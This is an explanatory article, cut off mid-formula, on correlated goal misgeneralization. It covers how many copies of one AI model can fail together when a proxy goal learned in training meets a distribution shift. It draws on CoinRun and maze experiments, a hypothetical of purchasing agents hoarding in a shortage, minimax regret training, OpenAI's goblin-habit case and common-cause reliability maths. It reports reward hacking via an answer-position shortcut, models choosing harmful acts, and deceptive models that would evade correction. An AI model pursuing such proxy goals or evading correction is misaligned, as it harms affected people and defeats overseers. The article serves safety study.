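# Correlated goal misgeneralization: when every copy of one AI model fails at the same time

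## The problem and the terms it needs

Correlated goal misgeneralization is a possible failure of widely used AI models. In training, a model learns a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. The difference has no visible effect as long as the world resembles the training data. When that changes, the running copies of the model go wrong in the same way at about the same time. This can happen without the copies conspiring or hiding anything, because each one is still competently pursuing the goal it learned in training.

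*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a "correlated automation failure", a cascade in which automated systems push one another out of the conditions they were trained for until society cannot recover. However, the systems in that scenario also seek influence of their own. A year later, Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another, so that either all of them would be safe or none would. These two essays spread the concern among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

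### Weights and copies

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the weights store whatever the model learns. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules.

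A trained model's weights are stored in a file, which a company loads onto many machines to serve many customers. Willison (2024) quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that the file never changes after launch and that every server loads it from the same original. A copy is one running instance of the model.

Copies with identical weights still differ in several ways. They receive different prompts (the instructions at the start of a task) and different context (the documents, messages and tool results that accumulate during the task). Some copies can only write text, while others can send email or place orders. Even two copies with the same input may answer differently, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called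 sampling. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, also lets businesses that build on a model give a copy a persona with another name, confine it to certain tasks and switch some default behaviours on or off.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of data. It changes the weights, so a fine-tuned version is strictly a new model, not a copy, even if the two are very similar. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one model or on very similar ones. The worry, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes it for software security, is that mistakes once limited to one decision-maker become mistakes of the whole system.

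This matters more when copies take actions as well as answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployment of AI agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents became more autonomous over the same period. Agents are systems whose actions directly affect their surroundings.

### When the learned goal is the wrong one

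The intended goal is what the developers want the model to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model meets and the ones it trained on. Some of the new situations may be distinguishing situations, in which the two goals require different actions. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, after a distribution shift, the model stays competent but pursues the proxy goal. The best-known laboratory case is an agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after researchers moved the coin.

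*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals by behaviour alone. If a model performs a task well in some setting without further adjustment, its behaviour there is consistent with the goal of doing that task, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal or amounts to a desire. The standard for a capability is looser, because the model only has to be able to do the task well after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal.

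Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more mathematical test for models that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, *R*. They compare how probable the model's path through the new environment, τ, is under two explanations. The first is that an agent produced the path by maximising some reward; averaging over the candidate rewards gives the probability p_agt(τ). The second is that a "device" produced it by running a fixed policy with no aim, which gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the model earns little of *R* while p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. The path can also be used to estimate which other reward, *R′*, the model appears to maximise. The test does not require that the model could have achieved the intended goal after the shift. Shah and colleagues added that condition because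 they would call a model that cannot do so incapable, whatever its goal.

Good training scores cannot rule out the problem. Two different settings of the weights may do equally well on every training example but behave differently on new ones. Shah and colleagues note that which setting a training run reaches depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance factors such as the random initial weights. Every copy of the trained model then has the same resulting weights.

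### A million purchasing copies

Suppose a developer trains a model to buy supplies, and a million firms each run a copy. The intended goal is to keep enough stock for the firm to go on working, at a reasonable cost and with some regard for what suppliers can deliver. Each firm uses 10 units of a certain part a day and has a stock target of 300 units, or thirty days' use. In the training data, supplies were plentiful and orders arrived in 5 days. Under those conditions, a buyer with the intended goal topped the stock up to target every time, because letting it slip gained the firm nothing. A buyer with a cruder rule, "never let stock fall below target", placed exactly the same orders. The developer's scoring rightly gave both buyers good marks, and the model happened to learn the crude rule.

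Then a large port closes and deliveries take 20 days. A sensible buyer would draw down the stock, since a thirty-day buffer exists for such disruptions, and postpone whatever can wait. The purchasing copy instead orders 150 extra units. Its arithmetic is correct, because staying above 300 units with 20-day deliveries requires 500 units in stock or on order, up from 350.

One firm that does this harms nobody. Suppose suppliers' warehouses hold 100 million units, enough to meet total demand for ten days. An extra order of 150 units makes no noticeable difference to that stock. But if a million firms do the same, they order 150 million extra units and empty the warehouses. Delivery times then lengthen again, the firms use the same calculation and place even larger orders, and a hospital whose staff order by hand can't buy any units.

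No single copy's record looks alarming, and no copy is well placed to notice the total. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* notes that many instances of a model exist only briefly, for one subtask, without knowing how it fits into the broader setting. Anthropic asks Claude to account for its many copies by imagining a thousand different users sending the same message, and to treat its reply more as a policy than as an individual choice. For example, one firm can reasonably order 150 extra units, but the result would be ruinous if a million firms did the same.

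Shah and colleagues produced a similar effect by rewarding an agent for chopping trees in a small grid world where trees grow back faster when more are standing. For efficiency, they ran the agent in 256 separate instances of that world at once. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared the trees from most of the worlds and then received almost no reward for a long period before it learned restraint. In a harsher version, where trees could not regrow from nothing, the loss was permanent. The agent's success had changed its surroundings, much as the purchasing copies' orders lengthen the delays they respond to. The parallel is limited because the 256 worlds did not share a stock of trees.

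Engineers would call the port closure, together with the flaw in the shared weights, a common cause, meaning a single fault or event that makes many parts of a system fail together. Correlated failures are failures that coincide more often than independent ones would. Suppose each of a million copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the copies fail independently, about 1,000 fail every day, rarely fewer than 900 or more than 1,100, and firms can plan for that. If they fail only through one common cause, all million fail on an average of one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. Both systems average 1,000 failures a day, but someone who watched the second for a year would have roughly a 70% chance of seeing no failures, and might well conclude that it was safer.

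### Incompetence, bad scoring and deception

An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the difference between goal misgeneralization and a loss of competence, which are easy to confuse. They used an agent that was rewarded in training for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this environment usually scores 0 or 1. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around every obstacle. Its score fell far below zero, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. Langosco and colleagues conclude more generally that incompetence causes only accidents, whereas a capable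 system with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. A purchasing copy that broke down in the shortage would send garbled orders that suppliers would reject, but suppliers fill the hoarding copy's orders because nothing is wrong with how they are written.

A badly specified reward is a related but separate problem, in which the developers' scoring is flawed and the model does what that scoring rewards. If the developer of the purchasing model had scored it on stock levels alone, training would have rewarded hoarding. In the invented case, the scoring also counted cost and the state of supply, so it would have penalized hoarding during a shortage, but no shortage occurred in training. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization requires that the model received correct feedback during training. The distinction matters in practice because rewriting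 a sound scoring rule and training on the same plentiful years will not remove the fault.

Finally, a deceptive model conceals its goal. It behaves well in training because good behaviour serves some further plan, and it would try to evade correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts misgeneralization with a learned optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to reach an objective at odds with the training objective, and which may conceal itself by design. A non-deceptive failure involves neither hiding nor any plan to escape correction. If asked why it ordered 150 extra units, a purchasing copy with such a fault will truthfully answer that stock would otherwise fall below target. Anthropic allows for this kind of fault in its own models when it writes that training may have given them mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the models being aware of it.

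Goal misgeneralization that involves no deception in a modest model could lead to deception in a more capable successor. Langosco and colleagues warn that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may come to deceive its operators because deception helps it reach that goal. The non-deceptive case still deserves separate attention because it requires much less of the model, which needs no long-range plan, no knowledge of its own training and no coordination among its copies.

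### The links in the argument

For one hidden fault to turn into a disaster, five things must all hold.

1. Training leaves the model with a proxy goal, and testing before release does not reveal it.
2. The copies share that goal in practice, in spite of their different prompts, tools and tasks.
3. A change in the world puts a large part of the copies into distinguishing situations at about the same time.
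4. The harm outruns correction capacity, meaning the people, tools, time and substitutes available to notice the fault, stop it and repair the damage. Rollback, the replacement of a deployed model with an earlier version, comes too late or does not help.
5. The harm is severe and lasting.

In the purchasing example, any of these steps could fail to happen. The developer might include a few shortages in the training data. Firms might say in their prompts that the buffer is meant to be used, or the port closure might affect only one region. Suppliers might cap each customer's orders, a precaution that is much older than AI and doesn't require understanding the model. And if the factories refill the warehouses within a month, the episode would be expensive but not catastrophic.

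The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first link, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of five links had an even chance, the whole chain would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%. That figure is only an illustration, and it covers one model meeting one shock. Over twenty independent occasions with the same odds, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 47%. The links themselves can't be treated as independent, because one condition can affect several of them. Heavy reliance on a single model, for instance, exposes more copies to the same shock and leaves fewer substitutes when people want to switch that model off.

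## How a wrong goal can pass through training unnoticed

Training scores a model's actions but not the reasons behind them, so a model with a proxy goal gets the same score as one with the intended goal if both goals lead to the same actions.

### Two goals, one score

Shah and colleagues give an example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 for yes, 0 for no). It multiplies each number by a factor, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. The factors that match Alice's true preferences are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three.

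In one past choice she took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop daytime flight costing 8. Her factors give the three flights totals of −10, −12 and −13. The factors 1, −5 and 2, which would suit somebody who likes paying more and flying at night, give totals of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight still has the highest total. With these factors, her choice also has the highest total in the second training example, where again only one flight was non-stop.

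The assistant can therefore learn the wrong factors and still predict Alice's past choices perfectly. Suppose it must then choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 9. Alice would much prefer the daytime flight, which she scores at −4 against −12 for the night flight. But the assistant books the night flight, because it scores that flight at 11 and the daytime flight at 4. More past choices of the same kind would not have helped. The assistant needed a distinguishing situation, in this case an example in which Alice chose between two non-stop flights.

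When two goals tie, a model's existing biases help to decide the outcome. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show this with a simplified model. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. Policy i has a share w_i of the mixture and earns an average reward r_i in training. The whole mixture earns R̄ on average. An adjustable number η_i sets each share, with w_i proportional to e^(η_i). Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, changes these numbers at the rate

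dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄).

Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually vanish. For two policies i and j that tie for the best reward, r*, subtracting one rate from the other gives

d/dt log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄).

As long as the mixture contains a worse policy, the reward r* earned by both the proxy and intended policies is greater than the average reward R̄, so whichever of the two began with the larger share pulls further ahead. Suppose the proxy policy starts with 30% and the intended policy with 20%, both earning a reward of 1, while a clumsy policy with the other 50% earns nothing. By the time the clumsy policy has shrunk to about 5%, the proxy policy has about 69% and the intended one about 26%. Training has widened the proxy's lead even though both policies earn the same reward.

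An experiment by the same researchers shows that a model can do much worse on tasks outside its training while its training score rises. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. One character answered questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A-labelled questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled ones. In a variant with years as labels, training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these faults deliberately, so the results don't indicate how often they arise on their own.

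### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, including one in the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied so much that the agent had to learn to run and jump in general instead of memorising moves. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the agent could earn the reward by learning either to reach the coin or to go right.

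When the coin was placed randomly, the agent generally still ran to the end of the level. To test whether it was heading for the wall there, the researchers made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The training method also used a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall. A single training run with a correct reward had therefore produced a different wrong goal in each network.

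Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it wherever it was.

The wrong goal was harder to remove in other cases. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the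 keys were useless. Collecting keys was never quite the same as earning reward, but the agent succeeded at it more often, and it was probably easier to learn.

### Language models, and which goal they learn

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so the term covers any system that learns, not only those trained by reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the two unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3, then gave the answer. Gopher performed well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. The ten dialogues were consistent with both that instruction and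 the rule "ask at least one question, then answer".

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded language models for choosing the correct answer, which they always placed at option A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.

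Some of the models could still do the maths. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option on a test item, its written reasoning supported the correct answer about 66% of the time, as judged by a second language model. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the right answer, put the figure at 19%. The two measures differ widely, but both found cases where the model could work out the answer and chose on some other basis. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the same reward mostly did not take the shortcut. Results also varied between model families and between runs of one model, so separately trained models need not learn the same proxy goal.

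Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in which goals agents acquire. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in small mazes. Most agents trained in two stages, with a different target object in each. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, in 276 combinations. The agents' choices were largely predictable, even though training had not determined how to choose. The researchers fitted a single score per object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting.

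Shape usually guided these agents more than colour did. But in one of the mazes built by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so general rules about which features attract a model are still unreliable. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features that were no longer part of the target. This is their most important finding for commercial models, because developers train language models in several stages, and a proxy goal from an early stage might likewise survive later training that does not contradict it.

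These experiments show that the fault can occur, but they give little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display it. They did not set out to create the fault in the agent that followed a misleading partner around coloured spheres, so that example is somewhat stronger evidence.

### How rare is too rare

The original CoinRun agent never saw a moved coin in training. Real training data may well contain a few situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, but a few may not be enough. In another small world by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields gave no points but could destroy a monster. An agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, learned to value shields. In tests of 200 steps, it kept collecting them after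 the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so it had the information needed to learn the right goal. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps experienced periods without monsters and did not have this problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) models this formally. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The dangerous case is α near 0 and β near 1. Scores run from 0 to 1. In each distinguishing situation, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than a constant C below the best possible score for the intended goal. Training in practice does not find the exact optimum, so in the model, it ends with some policy whose average score is within a small margin ε of the best.

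The paper's first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and scores more than βC below the best score there. This can happen because a policy that does everything right in ordinary situations and fails completely in distinguishing ones loses at most α on average in training, which is within the margin ε.

The purchasing model shows the sizes involved. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of its training cases had contained a shortage, so α = 0.001. A sensible buyer scores 1 in every case. A hoarding buyer scores 1 in ordinary cases and 0.2 in shortages. Over the whole of training, the hoarder averages

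0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.9992,

which is only 0.0008 below the sensible buyer. If training ends anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, the hoarder is acceptable, and it remains acceptable until shortages exceed 1.25% of the cases. The weights also change in response to batches of cases, and with batches of 256, about 77% of them would contain no shortage and give no push against hoarding at all. Now let a long disruption put 95% of deployed copies into a shortage. The hoarder's average falls to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the gap has grown from 0.0008 to 0.76.

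The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it leaves out the biases of the model and the training method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested whether it happens in three small maze worlds, with α between 0.00001 and 0.1. Under ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, agents in two of the worlds misgeneralized until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of training. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. Together with the 2% that worked in CoinRun, these results suggest that no single percentage is safe for every task.

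### Training on the situations with the most regret

The remedy they propose changes which situations the model trains on. The regret of a policy in a situation is the best score that any policy could achieve there minus the score that this policy achieves. In symbols, for a policy π, a situation θ and an expected score V,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of situations. Minimax regret training instead minimises the policy's largest regret over all possible mixes of situations. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps searching for situations where the current model has high regret, and the model trains on those.

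For the hoarding buyer, regret is 0 in ordinary cases and 0.8 in shortages. An ideal adversary would fill the training with shortages, which would raise the penalty for hoarding a thousandfold, from 0.0008 to 0.8. The adversary can do this without anyone knowing the proxy goal in advance. Regret is also a better guide than low scores for choosing training cases. If the cheese in a maze is walled off, every policy scores zero, so an adversary that selected for low scores would waste training on unsolvable mazes. Regret in those mazes is zero because no policy could have done better.

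A second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best possible in deployment. This holds for any value of β, as long as the adversary could have chosen the situations that arise in deployment.

The experiments mostly supported this. In the cheese world, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing mazes to find cheese away from the corner, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most flexible adversary, which could edit mazes as well as replay them, succeeded in all three worlds at every α tested above zero. However, that result relied on calculating the best possible score exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. With a practical estimate instead, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests, where high scores were rare and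 the estimate was therefore inaccurate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which designers are unsure how closely a proxy reward tracks the true one. It also names minimax regret as a promising direction and faces its own difficulty in estimating how often a policy visits each state.

The remedy depends on two further assumptions, which limit its use for a widely deployed model. First, the adversary must be able to produce a situation that distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. A developer can easily simulate a closed port, but training data has many features that never vary and that nobody thinks to vary. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. Second, the reward must be right in the rare situation. If the people who write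 the scoring rule have never dealt with a severe shortage, they may give a good response a low score, and training on the adversary's examples would then teach the model their mistake.

### The goblin habit

Developers of commercial models seldom publish enough about training for readers to trace an odd behaviour to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

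OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in their checks. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time, and no test score had dropped.

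Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked them to Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the excess. Staff then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with creature words.

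OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Reusing outputs probably strengthened the effect. Developers often use text that a model produced during reinforcement learning as examples in later training. A word that the reward had favoured could enter those examples and train the model to produce it more often. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

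OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first clear signs. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

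This was a habit of style, not a goal. A model with a misgeneralized goal, in the sense of Shah and colleagues, should perform some task other than the intended one nearly as well as possible. A model that pursued goblin mentions would work them into almost every answer, steer conversations towards folklore and find ways round an instruction not to use the word. OpenAI describes none of this. The models still answered questions and wrote code, but added unwanted mentions of goblins. The habit did little harm, unlike the flattery that an update to GPT-4o introduced to ChatGPT in 2025.

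The case also combines two kinds of fault. The reward unintentionally favoured creature words, and the behaviour then spread to conditions in which that reward did not apply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly specified goal and undesirable generalization can occur together. The spread is the fault relevant to proxy goals. A flaw in the training for a rarely used feature affected behaviour outside that feature, which a developer might not expect.

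The option-A experiment showed a similar spread under controlled conditions. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 50 questions on subjects that were not part of the training, such as biology and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of them after the biased training, compared with 27% after training with shuffled answers. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the biased model picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was one prompt and one small model, but it shows that a habit with no moral content can decide a moral choice. Retraining on shuffled questions only partly removed the habit. Two of the three runs of that model still chose A on about 84% of the 50 questions afterwards.

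### When good behaviour spreads

If training on a narrow set of tasks can spread a fault, it might also spread something useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote artificial conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or care about irreversible harm. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the trait. They trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation.

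The changed model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and that model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations. One of the 17 was a set of impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, on which its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

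The gains seem to have come from the reward rather than from the conversations alone. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked. More frequent refusals explain at most part of the effect. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when the researchers looked only at cases in which neither model refused, the changed model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

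A hostile prompt also had less effect on the changed model. On five health and mental health evaluations, a prompt that told the model to give bad medical guidance cut the comparison model's average score by 0.251 and the changed model's by 0.119. This matters for copies that run under many different prompts, since a trait that holds up under a hostile prompt is more likely to hold up under an ordinary one.

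These results give less reason to expect a harmful proxy goal wherever training data has a gap. A model with a broad tendency towards caution and honesty might handle a shortage sensibly even if it never trained on one. However, the average gain was smaller, 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used data from real use, which are the hardest to dismiss as artificial. Jagadeesh and colleagues also accept that some evaluations may depend on the same underlying traits as the training, which would make the two more similar than they look. The evaluations cover deception, scheming, cheating, safety and health, but not whether a purchasing model would let its stock run down when deliveries slow. That depends on what the model has learned about stock as well as on how honest and careful it is.

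## Why copies of one model fail together

The goal that a training run produces depends partly on chance, but every copy of the resulting model has the same goal. Suppose one training run in ten would produce a purchasing model that hoards, and tests before release cannot detect the problem. If a thousand firms each trained their own model independently, about a hundred would get one that hoards. If they all used copies from a single training run, there would be a 90% chance that none of the copies hoard and a 10% chance that all of them do.

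The expected number of hoarders is a hundred in both cases. But a thousand independent training runs produce a thousand sets of dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain situation, so good and bad luck largely cancels out across the firms. Copies all share one set of dispositions, so their luck does not cancel out. A firm that adds copies gets more work done, but it does not get an independent judgment.

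### How a small correlation adds up

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Let N be the number of copies and p the chance that any one copy fails on a given day. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of two copies. It is 0 if one copy's failure gives no information about the other's, and 1 if the two always fail together. The mean number of failures a day is Np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is

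Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Each of the N copies contributes p(1 − p) to the variance on its own, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the other N − 1 copies. With a million copies, there are so many contributions of the second kind that a very small ρ is enough for them to dominate the total. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the mean. For N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, it grows with ρ as follows.

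| Correlation ρ | Mean failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 32 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | about 45 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | about 318 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | about 3,160 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 31,600 |

Even a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, all copies fail together with probability 0.001 and otherwise none fail.

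When copies fail independently, the share that fails becomes more predictable as the number of copies grows. Going from a thousand copies to a million cuts the standard deviation of that share from 0.1% to about 0.003%. If the correlation between failures is ρ = 0.01, the same increase cuts it only from 0.33% to 0.32%. As N increases, the standard deviation falls toward √(ρp(1 − p)), where p is each copy's probability of failing, but never below it.

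The formula does not show how failures are distributed over time. With a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 3,160, daily failures can't be spread evenly around the mean, because their number never falls below zero. These figures could come from a system in which about 900 copies fail on most days, but a shock makes a tenth of all copies fail on one day in 1,000. They could also come from one in which about 990 copies fail on most days and all million fail on one day in 100,000, or roughly once in 270 years. Both systems have a ρ of about 0.01, but someone who had only seen ordinary days would estimate that ρ is close to zero in either case.

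### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers, who estimate how often equipment fails, have worked on this problem since the 1970s, with the nuclear industry in the lead. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides the failure rate λ of a device into two parts:

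λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The first part covers failures that affect only one device. The second covers failures from a common cause, which are assumed to disable every device at once. β is therefore the fraction of a device's failures that have a common cause. In the system that fails completely once in 270 years, β is 0.01, because one in a hundred of each copy's failures happens on a day when every copy fails. When failures are rare, β and ρ are nearly equal.

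Engineers use the model mainly to find out how much a backup is worth. Suppose that either of two identical sensors can shut down a plant, and that staff test both at regular intervals. Let x be a sensor's rate of hidden failures multiplied by the time between tests. The chance that neither sensor works when the plant needs it is about

[(1 − β)x]²/3 + βx/2.

With x = 0.02, a single sensor would be out of action 1% of the times the plant needed it. Adding a second, fully independent sensor would reduce that to about 0.013%, a 75-fold improvement. If β is 5%, the second sensor reduces it to about 0.062%, a 16-fold improvement. Common causes account for 0.05 percentage points of that 0.062%, and adding more sensors of the same kind would not remove that part. The same limit applies when a firm has one copy of a model check another copy's work.

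Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several devices to that cause. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, design, procedures and environment. In the purchasing case, the root cause is the hoarding rule, the coupling factor is the shared weights, and the port closure is the shock that triggers the failure. Under one widely used definition, which excludes knock-on effects, the first wave of extra orders is a common-cause failure, but the larger orders that follow once the warehouses are empty are part of a cascade.

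For industrial equipment, engineers usually take β from a checklist. The checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 5% for units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and devices that carry out a shutdown. An older checklist gives 30% for a design with the worst rating on every point.

These figures rest on expert judgement about physical equipment, which also wears out piece by piece. A model's weights do not wear out, and a copy's individual failures come from its inputs, its tools and the randomness of sampling, so β could be far higher for copies of a model. However, the assumption that a common cause disables every device is too strict for copies with different prompts. A later failure model, from 1977, gives each device a certain chance of failing when a shock arrives, which is closer to the case in which a tenth of the copies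 fail.

### Which errors do copies share?

One way to estimate ρ for a language model is to give it the same task many times and see whether it repeats its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. They drew at least 30 answers per task from a fixed model. On the science and knowledge tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the answers differed for some of the same reasons that deployed copies' answers do.

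They then split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

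Only the systematic part of a model's error makes its copies fail together, as the measure used for software repairs shows. If a model's code fails a check with probability P, the squared bias is P² and the variance is P(1 − P). P² is also the probability that two copies given the same task both fail that check, while P(1 − P) is the probability that the first fails and the second passes.

It follows that the correlation between two copies with the same task is

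ρ = 1 − I/(1 − p),

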